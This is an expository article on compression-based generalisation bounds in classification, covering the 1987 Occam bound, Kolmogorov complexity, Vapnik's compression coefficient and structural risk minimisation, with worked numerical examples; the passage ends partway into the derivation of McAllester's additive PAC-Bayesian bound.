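# Compression-based generalisation bounds in classification: Vapnik's compression coefficient and related results

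## Background to 1987: test error, code length and the first Occam bound

A compression-based generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how often a classifier will make mistakes on new data, given how few bits it takes to write the classifier down. A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam or not spam. Learning algorithms choose these rules using labelled examples, but a rule that fits those examples perfectly may still do badly on new ones. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when success on past examples carries over to future ones. Compression bounds are among its simplest results. They rest on the idea that a short rule that accounts for a long list of labels probably didn't do so by luck. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved a theorem based on this idea in 1987. Vladimir Vapnik gave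 his own version in 1995, using a ratio he called the compression coefficient, and researchers have since applied the same reasoning to neural networks.

### Test error and training error

Langford's (2005) *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* defines an example as an input x paired with a label y that takes one of two values. An unknown probability distribution produces the examples independently, and the learner receives m of them. The labels may be noisy, so the same x can appear with different labels. Independence is the one assumption that nobody can verify. Langford's own illustration, predicting rain from barometric pressure and cloud cover, does not quite satisfy it, since neighbouring days resemble each other.

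The test error, or risk, of a classifier is the probability R that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution as the training examples. The training error R̂ is the fraction of the m training examples that it mislabels. People care about R but can observe only R̂.

If we choose a classifier before seeing the examples, R̂ is an unbiased estimate of R. Each example is then like a flip of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability R, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. Langford's weather rule always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100, so its test error is between 30% and 47% at 90% confidence.

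The case of no errors is even easier. A classifier with test error R makes no errors on m examples with probability (1 − R)^m, which is at most e^(−Rm). We set e^(−Rm) equal to δ, the chance of being wrong that we will tolerate, and solve for R. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier that makes no errors has R at most ln(1/δ)/m. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.3%.

Training error can be much lower than test error when the same examples are used to choose the classifier. Imagine 2^20 classifiers, about a million, that assign labels by coin flip, so each has a test error of 50%. Each has a 1 in 2^20 chance of labelling twenty examples correctly. On average, then, one of the million gets all twenty right, and an algorithm that searches for the best fit will probably find a classifier with a training error of zero and a test error of 50%. With 1,000 examples, a perfect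 match is almost impossible, but the best fit among the million will still have a training error of only about 42%, even though its test error is 50%.

One solution is to hold some examples back, train the algorithm on the rest, and count its errors on the held-out examples. *Basics of generalization theory*, a Princeton course chapter, acknowledges that this estimates the error without any theory, and says theory is useful for explaining why some methods generalise and others don't. Langford objects that the algorithm can't learn from the held-out examples, and that for some natural learning problems, training on them too would reduce the test error from 50% to 0%.

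### One sample, many classifiers

The other approach is to train on all the data and loosen the error bound to account for the search over classifiers. This uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Kearns and Vazirani give roughly the following argument in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*.

Write down N classifiers before any data arrive. Choose a threshold ε and call a classifier bad if its test error exceeds ε. One bad classifier survives all m examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most N bad classifiers, so the probability that any of them survives is at most N(1 − ε)^m, which is at most N·e^(−εm). Set this last quantity equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier on the list that makes no training errors satisfies

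R ≤ (ln N + ln 1/δ) / m.

The guarantee covers every hypothesis on the list that fits the sample, so the algorithm can choose among them in any way. It can try all N, stop at the first one that fits, or use a heuristic. The only requirement is that the list is fixed before the data are seen.

To compare this bound with later ones, we use m = 1,000 training examples, a code book of N = 2^20 classifiers fixed before the examples are seen, and δ = 0.05 throughout. Then ln N is 13.9 and ln 1/δ is 3.0, so the bound is their sum divided by 1,000, or about 1.7%. For a single classifier picked in advance, it would be 0.3%, so choosing among a million classifiers adds only 1.4 percentage points. Doubling the size of the code book adds less than a tenth of a point.

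The union bound can be loose because adding probabilities counts overlapping events more than once. If all million classifiers were the same rule under different names, 0.3% would be the correct figure. But Langford shows that the bound can't be improved much without further information about the problem. In his construction, a coin flip picks the label, and the input is a row of bits, one per classifier. Each bit agrees with the label independently with the same probability, and each classifier predicts the value of its own bit. The classifiers' mistakes are then independent, and the exact version of the bound (without the rounding from (1 − ε)^m to e^(−εm)) fails with probability at least δ − δ². At δ = 0.05 this is 4.75%, compared with the 5% the theorem allows.

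### Codes and weights

The term ln N is a code length multiplied by ln 2. Identifying one item in a list of N takes log₂ N bits, so each classifier in the running example's code book has a 20-bit name, and ln N = 20 × ln 2. Kearns and Vazirani interpret this as compression. Suppose two people both have the code book and the 1,000 unlabelled inputs, but only one knows the labels. If some classifier in the book fits the labels, that person can convey all 1,000 of them by sending the classifier's 20-bit name.

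Names need not all have the same length, and it would be useful to give short names to the classifiers one expects to need. But names of different lengths can be ambiguous when strung together, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) illustrate in *Algorithmic Information Theory* with the string 0000. If 0, 00 and 000 are all codewords, the receiver can't tell whether 0000 means 00 followed by 00 or 0 followed by 000. A prefix code, such as 0, 10, 110, 111, avoids this because no codeword begins another, so a receiver reading from the left knows when each word has ended.

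The codeword lengths ℓ of a prefix code satisfy Kraft's inequality, meaning that the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all codewords is at most 1. Each codeword can be read as the opening binary digits of numbers between 0 and 1. The word 10 corresponds to the numbers that begin 0.10…, an interval of width 1/4, and a word of length ℓ corresponds to an interval of width 2^(−ℓ). Since no codeword begins another, the intervals don't overlap, and their total width is at most 1. The four words above have intervals of width 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. Conversely, given any lengths that satisfy the inequality, one can lay the intervals side by side, widest first, and read off a prefix code. Grünwald and Vitányi add that every code a receiver can decode without ambiguity has a prefix code with the same lengths, so restricting to prefix codes doesn't require longer codewords.

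Kraft's inequality makes code lengths and probabilities interchangeable. A codeword of length ℓ corresponds to a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and the weights add up to at most 1. Conversely, a classifier of weight P can have a codeword of −log₂ P bits, rounded up. Learning theorists call a set of such weights a prior, though Langford puts the word in quotation marks because the weights needn't express anybody's beliefs. Bayesian statistics needs a prior probability for each hypothesis, which is often unknown. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe how a probability derived from a code can stand in for it.

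With weights in hand, the union bound no longer has to treat all classifiers alike. The plain version splits the tolerated failure probability δ into N equal shares. The weighted version gives a classifier c, with a codeword of ℓ(c) bits, the share δ × 2^(−ℓ(c)). The shares add up to at most δ by Kraft's inequality, and for each classifier the earlier calculation goes through with its own share in place of δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the code that makes no training errors satisfies

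R(c) ≤ (ℓ(c) ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / m.

The code may now contain infinitely many classifiers. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives the values below, shown next to the slightly sharper ones obtained without rounding to e^(−εm).

| Description length of the classifier | Bound, simple formula | Bound, without rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits (one classifier, picked in advance) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
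| 20 bits | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 100 bits | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| 500 bits | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| 1,000 bits | 69.6% | 50.1% |

The unrounded figure is 1 − 2^(−(ℓ + log₂ 1/δ)/m). It reaches 50%, the error of blind guessing, when ℓ + log₂ 1/δ equals m. At δ = 0.05 the extra term is 4.3 bits. For a classifier without training errors, the bound is therefore vacuous unless the classifier's description is more than about four bits shorter than the list of labels, so the description must compress the labels.

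The bound holds only if the code is fixed before anyone sees the data. Someone who found a classifier that fits the data and only then gave it the codeword 0 would compute a meaningless bound of 0.4%. Descriptions of unequal length also need a few extra bits, because the receiver has to know where each one ends. Grünwald and Vitányi give a standard prefix code that turns any n-bit string into a codeword of about n + 2 log₂ n + 1 bits, so a 100-bit description takes about 114 bits.

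### The theorem of 1987

*Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987) addressed a definition of learning that Leslie Valiant had proposed three years earlier, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. An unknown rule from a known class labels the examples without noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learning algorithm must return a classifier whose test error is at most ε. The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

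An obvious strategy is to return the shortest classifier consistent with the data, meaning the shortest one that makes no training errors. But as Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) recount in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, finding it is NP-hard for some classes, including certain Boolean formulas and finite automata. Nobody knows an efficient method for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The 1987 paper shows that returning a nearly shortest consistent classifier is enough.

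"Occam's Razor" (1987) defines an Occam algorithm in terms of s, the length in bits of the rule that generates the labels. Given m examples, the algorithm must run in polynomial time and return a consistent classifier of at most s^β × m^α bits, where β and α are constants and α is less than 1. The description may therefore grow with the data, but only more slowly than the data do. This is a weak condition, and it only has to rule out the trivial solution of storing every example in a look-up table. Such a table is always consistent, but its description grows in proportion to m, and no one would expect it to predict the labels of new examples.

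The number of examples that suffices follows from the bound above. The test error is at most ε if each of the two terms, ℓ ln 2/m and ln(1/δ)/m, is at most ε/2. Putting s^β × m^α in place of ℓ and solving for m gives the sample size that Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, quote for the 1987 theorem:

m = the larger of (2/ε) ln(1/δ) and (2 ln 2 × s^β / ε)^(1/(1−α)).

Because of the exponent 1/(1 − α), the required sample size rises steeply as compression gets worse. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and s^β = 20, about 280 examples are enough if the length of the output doesn't depend on m (α = 0). If the length grows like the square root of m (α = 1/2), the formula gives about 77,000. As α approaches 1, the exponent goes to infinity.

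Kearns and Vazirani apply the theorem to learning short conjunctions. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 yes-or-no features, and the true rule is a conjunction of three conditions, such as "feature 12 and feature 407 and not feature 890". Each feature can appear plainly, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3^1000 conjunctions, and naming an arbitrary one takes about 1,585 bits. That is too many for a useful bound with 1,000 labelled examples. A greedy method finds a shorter description. It first discards every condition that some positive example contradicts. Then it repeatedly picks the remaining condition that excludes the most negative examples not yet excluded, until none is left. When three conditions would be enough, the method picks at most 3 × ln 1,000, so no more than 21. Each condition takes 11 bits to name, which makes at most 231 bits in all, and the bound at m = 1,000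 drops to about 16%. The method need not find the shortest conjunction for this bound to hold.

Early statements of the bound were looser than the one derived here. Littlestone and Warmuth's *Relating Data Compression and Learnability* (1986) is about compression to a few training examples, and it quotes the Blumer bound as a special case of its own bound, in the form m ≥ (2/ε)(ln 1/δ + ln N). The factor of 2 comes from rounding for convenience in the algebra. With it, the running example would give 3.4% instead of 1.7%.

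Compression is sufficient for learning, and in 1990 Board and Pitt proved a partial converse, that learning implies compression for any class closed under exception lists. A class has this property if its rules can absorb a list of exceptions and still belong to the class. Board and Pitt's construction gives each of the m training examples probability 1/m and runs any PAC learner on that distribution with a small ε. The learner returns a classifier that errs on at most εm of the examples. Adding a list of those exceptions makes the classifier consistent with the sample, and for large m the result is also much shorter than the data. The length of the output in their version depended on δ, which the 1987 definition doesn't allow. Keinath-Esmail removed that dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023).

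### Kolmogorov complexity

The bound is tighter for shorter descriptions, and Kolmogorov complexity measures how short a description can be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at this idea between 1960 and 1966. Solomonoff's purpose was close to the present one. According to Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, he was looking for a single "universal" prior to use whenever the right prior is unknown.

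Ten thousand 1s in a row and the first ten thousand digits of π both have very low complexity, because short programs can print them. A typical string of coin flips has a complexity close to its own length, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Grünwald and Vitányi show that fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. If the 1,000 labels of a training set were coin flips, the chance that a program more than 20 bits shorter than the labels could print them would be below one in a million. The counting is the same as in the union-bound argument, but applied to the data.

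The definition depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. If x has a short program in Java, it also has a program in Lisp, made up of a Java interpreter written in Lisp followed by the Java program. The interpreter has the same length for every x, so the two complexities never differ by more than some constant C. C hardly matters for very long strings, but it can matter a great deal for a training set of ordinary size. At m = 1,000, an interpreter of 1,000 bits would add 69 percentage points to the bound. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that the theory is meaningful only for strings of increasing length, and that the exact complexity of one particular string means little.

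No program can compute the complexity K of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least M. The second program would consist of the first one, a loop and the number M, which takes only about 2 log₂ M bits to write down. For large enough M, it would be shorter than M bits but would print a string that no program shorter than M bits can print, which is a contradiction. The argument resembles the paradox of "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words", a phrase that describes the number in fewer than twenty words. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) attributes to Kolmogorov the stronger result that no computable function that grows without limit stays below K. So no general method can certify that long data lack a much shorter description.

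Upper bounds on K(x) are easy to find. In principle, one can run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest that has printed x so far. Its length never increases and eventually reaches K(x). But Vitányi (2020) points out in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* that there is no guarantee of how fast it converges, so one never knows whether a shorter program that will print x is still running. In practice, people use a compressor such as gzip. The compressed file together with the decompressor is a program that prints x, so K(x) is at most the size of the compressed file plus a constant.

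The shortest self-delimiting programs form a prefix code, so their lengths K(c) satisfy Kraft's inequality and can replace ℓ(c) in the Occam bound for classification. The resulting bound cannot be computed, because K(c) is uncomputable. Using the code lengths of a real compressor instead gives a computable bound that is weaker but still valid, provided the compressor was chosen before seeing the data.

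The ideal version is still useful in theory. Li and colleagues use it to work out how many examples a learner needs, and they allow the description to refer to the true rule. One of their cases is a simplified model of DNA sequencing, in which the learner has to reconstruct a string of 3 billion letters from random fragments of 500 letters. Laboratories did this with a greedy program that repeatedly merges the two fragments with the largest overlap. Li and colleagues assume that its output is about twice as long as the target. Describing that output by pointers into the true sequence takes far fewer bits than writing it out letter by letter, and this reduces the number of fragments needed by a factor of about seven. The code is legitimate because the true sequence existed before the sample did. The laboratory doesn't know that sequence, though, so the result is a guarantee about sample size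 and can't be turned into a figure for a particular experiment.

### VC dimension

The bounds so far apply only to finite or countable classes of classifiers. Many familiar classes are uncountable, such as the straight lines that divide a plane into two halves. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had dealt with such classes in 1971 by counting the ways a class can label a finite set of points. The VC dimension of a class, d, is the size of the largest set of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For half-planes d is 3. A line can separate any subset of three points from the rest, as long as the three don't lie on one line. With four points, some labelling is always impossible. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them, and if the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.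 In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that a finite d can replace the number of classifiers in the sample-size theorem, though the constants are larger. A code book of 2^20 classifiers has a VC dimension of at most 20, since labelling d points in every way takes 2^d different classifiers. With d = 20 and δ = 0.05, their theorem requires more than 1,000 examples to guarantee a test error of at most 50%, whereas the bound based on the number of classifiers guarantees 1.7% with 1,000 examples.

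## 1995: Vapnik's compression coefficient

The Occam bound starts with a classifier and measures the length of its description. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (first edition 1995), Vapnik (2000) started with the labels instead. He wrote m independent training examples as two strings, one of inputs and one of m binary labels, and asked whether the label string is random given the inputs.

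"Random" is used in Kolmogorov's 1965 sense, in which a string is random if no program much shorter than the string can print it. By Vapnik's account, Kolmogorov complexity became a tool of learning theory only in 1978, when Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the rule of choosing the hypothesis that gives the shortest total code for hypothesis and data. Vapnik wanted to know whether a short code also guarantees a low test error.

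Knowing the inputs can make a label string much easier to compress. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers picked at random, and the label is 1 when the number is even. On its own, the label string looks like a series of coin flips, and no program can shorten it by much. But anyone who has the inputs can rebuild it from a rule of a few words. Because the examples are independent, a label can depend on its own input but not on the other inputs, so Vapnik considered only rules that take one input and return one label.

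### Building the code

As before, a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the inputs share a code book fixed in advance. It contains N classifiers, which Vapnik calls tables, and each gives a label for every possible input. He assumes that N is much smaller than 2^m. A finite table requires inputs that take finitely many values, but Vapnik notes that the number of values doesn't affect the bound, and he also allows tables with infinitely many entries. The receiver already has the code book, so the size of a table doesn't affect the length of the message.

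If a table reproduces all m labels, the message is only that table's number, which takes ⌈log₂ N⌉ bits (log₂ N rounded up to a whole number). Vapnik calls the ratio of this length to m the compression coefficient, K(T). In the running example, K(T) is 20/1,000, or 0.020.

Usually no table is perfect. The sender then picks the table T that makes the fewest errors, k, and adds a list of corrections. von Luxburg, Bousquet and Schölkopf (2004), in *A Compression Approach to Support Vector Model Selection*, illustrate this with a message that names classifier 7 and the misclassified points 3, 14 and 20. The receiver labels all the inputs with classifier 7 and flips those three labels. Vapnik's message contains the following parts:

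- The number of the table, which takes ⌈log₂ N⌉ bits.
- The number of errors, which takes ⌈log₂ k⌉ + Δ_k bits. The extra Δ_k bits let the receiver see where this number ends, and for k above 2 there are fewer than 2 log₂ log₂ k of them.
- The positions of the errors. There are C(m, k) ways to choose k positions out of m, so sender and receiver can list them all in an agreed order, and the sender gives the place of the right one in ⌈log₂ C(m, k)⌉ bits.

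Vapnik assumes that k is at most m/2. If a table is wrong more often than that, the sender can use it with every label reversed, at the price of one more bit. Adding up the parts and dividing by the m bits that the plain labels would take gives

K(T) = (⌈log₂ N⌉ + ⌈log₂ C(m, k)⌉ + ⌈log₂ k⌉ + Δ_k) / m.

Suppose the best table in the running example makes 10 errors on the 1,000 examples. The table number takes 20 bits. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to place 10 errors among 1,000 labels, so specifying their positions takes 78 bits. The number 10 itself takes 4 bits, plus at most 3.5 to mark its end. The total is about 106 bits, so K(T) is about 0.106. Most of the bits describe the positions of the errors, at nearly 8 bits per error.

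### Code length and Kolmogorov complexity

The message length, m × K(T), is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the label string given the inputs, up to a constant. Adding the code book and decoding instructions to the message gives a program that prints the labels. The code book and instructions do not depend on the labels, so their length counts as the constant.

That constant may be very large. A code book of a million arbitrary tables takes far more than 1,000 bits to write out. The constant is small only if a short program can generate the tables, for example by running through all rules of a certain form. Otherwise the code book has to be treated as given to the program, like the inputs. The test-error bound avoids this difficulty because its proof uses the number of tables, not Kolmogorov complexity.

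By the earlier counting argument, the chance that 1,000 fair coin flips would fit into a 106-bit message is below 2^(−893), which is small enough to settle Vapnik's question about randomness.

A small K(T) doesn't necessarily mean that the labels depend on the inputs, although Vapnik concludes that it does. Suppose 99% of labels are 0, whatever the input. A table that always returns 0 will make about 10 errors on 1,000 examples, which gives a small coefficient. Such labels could come from a heavily biased coin, though not from a fair one. The theorem covers how well the table predicts, and the table does predict well, since it will also be wrong on only about 1% of new examples.

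### The theorem

Vapnik's Theorem 4.3 applies when there are more than 6 examples and the table errs on fewer than half of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error of the table T used for the compression satisfies

R(T) < 2 (K(T) ln 2 − (ln δ)/m).

Here −ln δ equals the ln 1/δ in the earlier bounds. For 10 training errors and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2 × (0.106 × 0.693 + 0.003), or 15.3%. With a perfect table, K(T) is 0.020 and the bound is 3.4%.

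Constants differ between versions of the theorem. Von Luxburg and colleagues, citing Vapnik's 1998 book, give the bound as 2 ln 2 × K(T) − (ln δ)/m, without doubling the last term. In the running example, this lowers the bound by 0.3 percentage points.

The proof starts from a bound for a finite set of classifiers that allows training errors. One way to derive that bound is to fix a single table with test error R. A standard result on coin flips, the Chernoff bound, limits how lucky the table can be: its training error is below R by t or more with probability at most e^(−mt²/(2R)). As in the finite-class argument for classifiers without errors, give each of the N tables an equal share δ/N of the tolerated failure probability. Writing L for ln N + ln 1/δ, one finds that with probability at least 1 − δ every table satisfies R − R̂ ≤ √(2RL/m). Squaring both sides and solving the quadratic equation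 for R gives the inequality that Vapnik uses:

R ≤ k/m + (L/m) (1 + √(1 + 2k/L)).

In the running example L is 16.9, and for 10 errors this bound is 5.2%.

Vapnik then loosens the bound until it depends on K(T). He says only that the necessary inequality is easy to check, and it does take just a few lines. The square root √(1 + z) is never more than 1 + z/2. Applying this with z = 2k/L shows that the right-hand side is at most (2/m)(L + k). Next, k can be replaced by ln C(m, k), provided the latter is at least as large. For k up to m/2, this is true whenever m is above 6. At m = 6 it narrowly fails, since 3 errors can fall among 6 examples in 20 ways and ln 20 is 2.996. The result is

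R ≤ (2/m) (ln N + ln C(m, k) + ln 1/δ).

The first two logarithms equal ln 2 times the number of bits needed to encode the table number and the error positions. Those bits are part of the message, so there are at most m × K(T) of them, and the theorem follows.

These steps raise the 5.2% to 15.3%. Replacing the square root raises it only to 5.4%. Replacing k by ln C(m, k) then raises it to 14.2%, because 10 becomes 53.9. Most of the remaining increase comes from sending the number of errors, which the proof doesn't need.

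The theorem also covers a series of code books, each containing all the tables in the previous one and some more. The sender must then also state which code book is in use, which takes ⌈log₂ j⌉ bits for code book j, plus a few to mark the end. Vapnik states without proof that the bound still holds. This can be proved with the weights from the Occam bound. Code book j is assigned a failure probability of δ × 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its codeword in a prefix code. This raises ln 1/δ by ℓ ln 2, exactly as much as the extra ℓ bits of message add to m × K(T) × ln 2. Identifying the fifth code book takes fewer than 7 bits, which adds less than one percentage point to the bound at m = 1,000.

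### When the bound is vacuous

Vapnik's bound is below 50% only if K(T) ln 2 is less than 1/4, so K(T) must be less than 0.36 even when the term with δ is negligible. Compressing the labels to half their length is therefore not enough. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the message can be at most 356 bits long.

Errors use up this allowance quickly. The table below keeps the code book of 2^20 tables and varies only the number of training errors.

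| Training errors out of 1,000 | Message length in bits | K(T) | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.020 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 106 | 0.106 | 15.3% |
| 30 | 221 | 0.221 | 31.2% |
| 60 | 355 | 0.355 | 49.8% |
| 100 | 498 | 0.498 | 69.6% |

More data doesn't remove the problem. If a table misclassifies a fraction p of the training examples, encoding the positions of the errors takes about H(p) bits per label, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy. As the sample grows, the bits per label needed for the table number shrink toward zero, but those needed for the errors don't. K(T) therefore cannot fall below about H(p), and the bound cannot fall below about 2 ln 2 × H(p). This lower limit reaches 0.5 at p = 6.9%, where H(p) = 0.36, so a table with a training error above about 7% gets a vacuous bound at any sample size. Noisy labels alone can easily push the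 training error above that level.

Even when the training error is below 7%, the bound can be far above the test error. For one table chosen in advance, training error and test error converge as the sample grows. If both converge to 1%, Vapnik's bound approaches about 11%, and if both converge to 5%, it approaches about 40%.

### Vapnik's assessment

Vapnik thought the result powerful because it requires so little information. He lists the details that one can do without:

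- how many examples there were,
- how the series of code books was organised,
- which code book the sender used,
- how many tables it contained,
- how many training errors the table made.

The sample size does appear in the term (ln δ)/m, but Vapnik considers this term negligible unless δ or m is very small. In the running example with 10 errors, the term contributes 0.6 of the 15.3 percentage points.

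He also says the bound is "not much worse" than the finite-class bound it came from. This is true with no errors, when both give 3.4%. With 10 errors, however, his bound gives 15.3% and the finite-class bound gives 5.2%. With 60 errors, the figures are 49.8% and 12.5%.

Vapnik also claims that nobody could improve the bound by more than a factor of 2, on the grounds that for a perfect table the factor 2 can be replaced by 1. This is easier to accept for bounds that use only K(T). A coefficient of 0.106 can arise from 10 errors and a code book of 2^20 tables, or from no errors and a code book of 2^106 tables. In the second case the exact Occam bound is 7.4%, and Langford's construction with independent classifiers shows that it can't be improved much without further information. A bound computed from K(T) alone must hold in both cases, so at K(T) = 0.106 it can hardly go below 7.4%, about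 half of Vapnik's 15.3%. If k = 10 and N = 2^20 are also known, the finite-class bound gives 5.2%. Knowing k can tighten the bound by much more than a factor of 2, as it does for 60 errors, from 49.8% to 12.5%.

### The weak point: choosing a code book

Theorem 4.3 holds for any code book but does not show how to construct one, which Vapnik calls the weak point of MDL. A code book contains finitely many tables, but most practical classifiers have continuous parameters, so the designer must choose a finite set of classifiers. Vapnik calls this set "smart" if it is small but contains a good approximation to every classifier that might be needed. He considers finding such a set extremely hard.

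For example, a classifier might compare a number x between 0 and 1 with a threshold. A code book of 1,024 evenly spaced thresholds needs only 10 bits per table. If the inputs are also spread evenly, the nearest threshold in the book disagrees with the ideal one on at most 1 input in 2,048. But if all the inputs lie between 0.5000 and 0.5005, no threshold in the book separates them, and every table gives them the same label. A better code book would put its thresholds where the inputs are, which requires knowing where they are in advance. Descriptions also get longer as the number of parameters grows. Rounding each of 100 weights to 10 bits gives a description of 1,000 bits, as long as the list of labels in the running example.

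Vapnik's own case is much larger, since his experiments with support vector machines, a type of classifier he had helped to invent, used linear functions in a space of about 10^13 dimensions. He limited the size of the coefficients, which brought the VC dimension d of the class down to between 100 and 1,000. If such a function separates m training examples without error, its test error is guaranteed to be at most proportional to d ln m/m, regardless of the number of dimensions. A code that matched this bound would need a book of about m^d tables. With m = 10,000 and d = 100, a table number would take about 1,330 bits, and Vapnik's bound would be 18.5%. The obvious method of rounding every coefficient gives about m^(10^13) tables, and a table number of more than 10^14 bits.

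Von Luxburg and colleagues see a disadvantage in the theorem's requirement that the set of classifiers be finite and independent of the training data. Their own codes for support vector machines adapt to the data, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In his notes *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi says MDL hasn't fully convinced him, partly because of the choice of a coding scheme for models and partly because in practice it isn't clearly much better than other ways of penalising complexity. One can also describe a classifier by a few of the training examples instead of a codeword fixed in advance, and *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) proves that this works for every class with finite VC dimension.

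### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik's alternative to MDL is structural risk minimisation (SRM), which he and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974. The simplest way to learn, choosing the classifier with the lowest training error in a class, works well if the sample is large compared with the VC dimension. Vapnik calls a sample small if the ratio m/d of sample size to VC dimension is below about 20. With a small sample, a low training error does not guarantee a low test error, so the learner also has to control the size of the class.

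To do this, one arranges the classifiers before seeing the data into nested sets, each contained in the next and each with a finite VC dimension. The union of all the sets may have infinite VC dimension. In each set, one finds the classifier with the lowest training error and computes a bound on its test error. Vapnik's bound is

R ≤ R̂ + (E/2) (1 + √(1 + 4R̂/E)), where E = 4 (d (ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / m.

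Larger sets have lower training errors but a larger E. SRM selects the classifier for which the bound is lowest.

Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, uses the example of polynomial curves that separate two classes of points in a plane. The curves are ordered by degree, starting with straight lines. The set of curves of each degree has a finite VC dimension, but the set of all polynomial curves does not. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The table below gives hypothetical training errors for the best curves of degrees 1 to 4, and the resulting bounds.

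| Degree of the curve | VC dimension | Training error | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 10 | 2.5% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 15 | 2.4% | 9.3% |

SRM would select the quadratic curve, although the cubic and quartic curves fit the data better. Dividing δ among the four sets, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously, changes the figures by about a tenth of a percentage point.

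The nested sets can also be made of neural networks. Vapnik suggests increasing the number of hidden units step by step, or gradually loosening a limit on the size of the weights. He notes that weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, is a way of doing the latter. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, by Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, describes SRM as matching a classifier's capacity to the amount of training data, and applies it to linear classifiers of handwritten digits. According to lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, practitioners usually just try several classes of classifiers and keep the one that does best on held-out data.

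The VC dimension does not always match the number of parameters. Sterkenburg repeats an example from Vapnik's book of a sine-wave classifier, sin(αx), whose only parameter is α. With a suitable α, the wave can fit any labelling of arbitrarily many well-placed points, so the VC dimension is infinite. Code length also reflects this flexibility, because an α that fits m arbitrary labels takes about as many bits to write down as the labels themselves.

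### MDL against structural risk minimisation

Vapnik's code books are nested sets of this kind, each with a finite number of classifiers, so he can compare MDL directly with SRM. He concludes that MDL works well where there is an obvious way to build a code book, but that even then it is no better than SRM, because he obtained the MDL bound by loosening the SRM bound.

The two rules may also select different tables. Suppose the best table in a book of 2^20 makes 10 errors on 1,000 examples, and the best table in a larger book of 2^60 makes 3. Ignoring the few bits needed to name the book, the message takes 106 bits with the smaller book and about 91 with the larger one, so MDL selects the table with 3 errors. The finite-class bounds are 5.2% for the table with 10 errors and 9.5% for the table with 3, so SRM selects the table with 10 errors. These bounds are only guarantees, and either table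 might have the lower test error. MDL gives training errors more weight than the finite-class bound does. Near k = 10, removing one error justifies a description about 6 bits longer under MDL, but little more than one bit longer under the bound.

Vapnik's conclusion holds when SRM uses the number of classifiers in each set, as in his proof, but not when it uses only the VC dimension. For the running example's code book, with d = 20 and no training errors, the VC bound above is 46.6%, while Vapnik's compression bound is 3.4%.

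Supporters of MDL would also object to the standard Vapnik judges it by. In his foreword to Grünwald's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007), Rissanen says that the aim is to find a good explanation of the data, not to estimate a "true" mechanism that generated them. Vapnik assumes that an unknown distribution produces both old and new examples, and considers only errors on the new ones. Grünwald does claim that MDL automatically protects against overfitting, which also concerns new data. But Vapnik's code is a two-part code, which first names a hypothesis and then corrects its mistakes, and Grünwald calls the MDL built on such codes "crude". Most of his book is about "refined" MDL, which uses universal codes. Theorem 4.3 does not cover these codes, which compress the data almost as well as whichever code in a given family is best for those data.

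## From 1998: bounds that add description length to training error

Vapnik's message lists the positions of the training errors, which a bound on test error doesn't need. The training error can be computed directly and is already a rough estimate of the test error. An additive bound therefore encodes only the classifier, and adds to the training error a term that grows with the code length.

David McAllester of AT&T Labs pointed out such a bound in 1998. He was mainly interested in Bayesian learning algorithms, which start from a prior over classifiers. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999), he wanted to keep the prior as a way to encode expectations about a problem, but with a guarantee that holds even if those expectations are wrong.

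### The derivation

If a classifier c is chosen before the data arrive, its training error R̂(c) is an average of m independent results. By Hoeffding's inequality of 1963, the probability that its expected error R(c) exceeds R̂(c) by t or more is therefore at most e^(−2mt²).

As in the weighted Occam bound, give every classifier a weight P(c) and the share δ × P(c) of the tolerated failure probability. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to this share and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

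R(c) ≤ R̂(c) + √((ln 1/P(c) + ln 1/δ) / (2m)).

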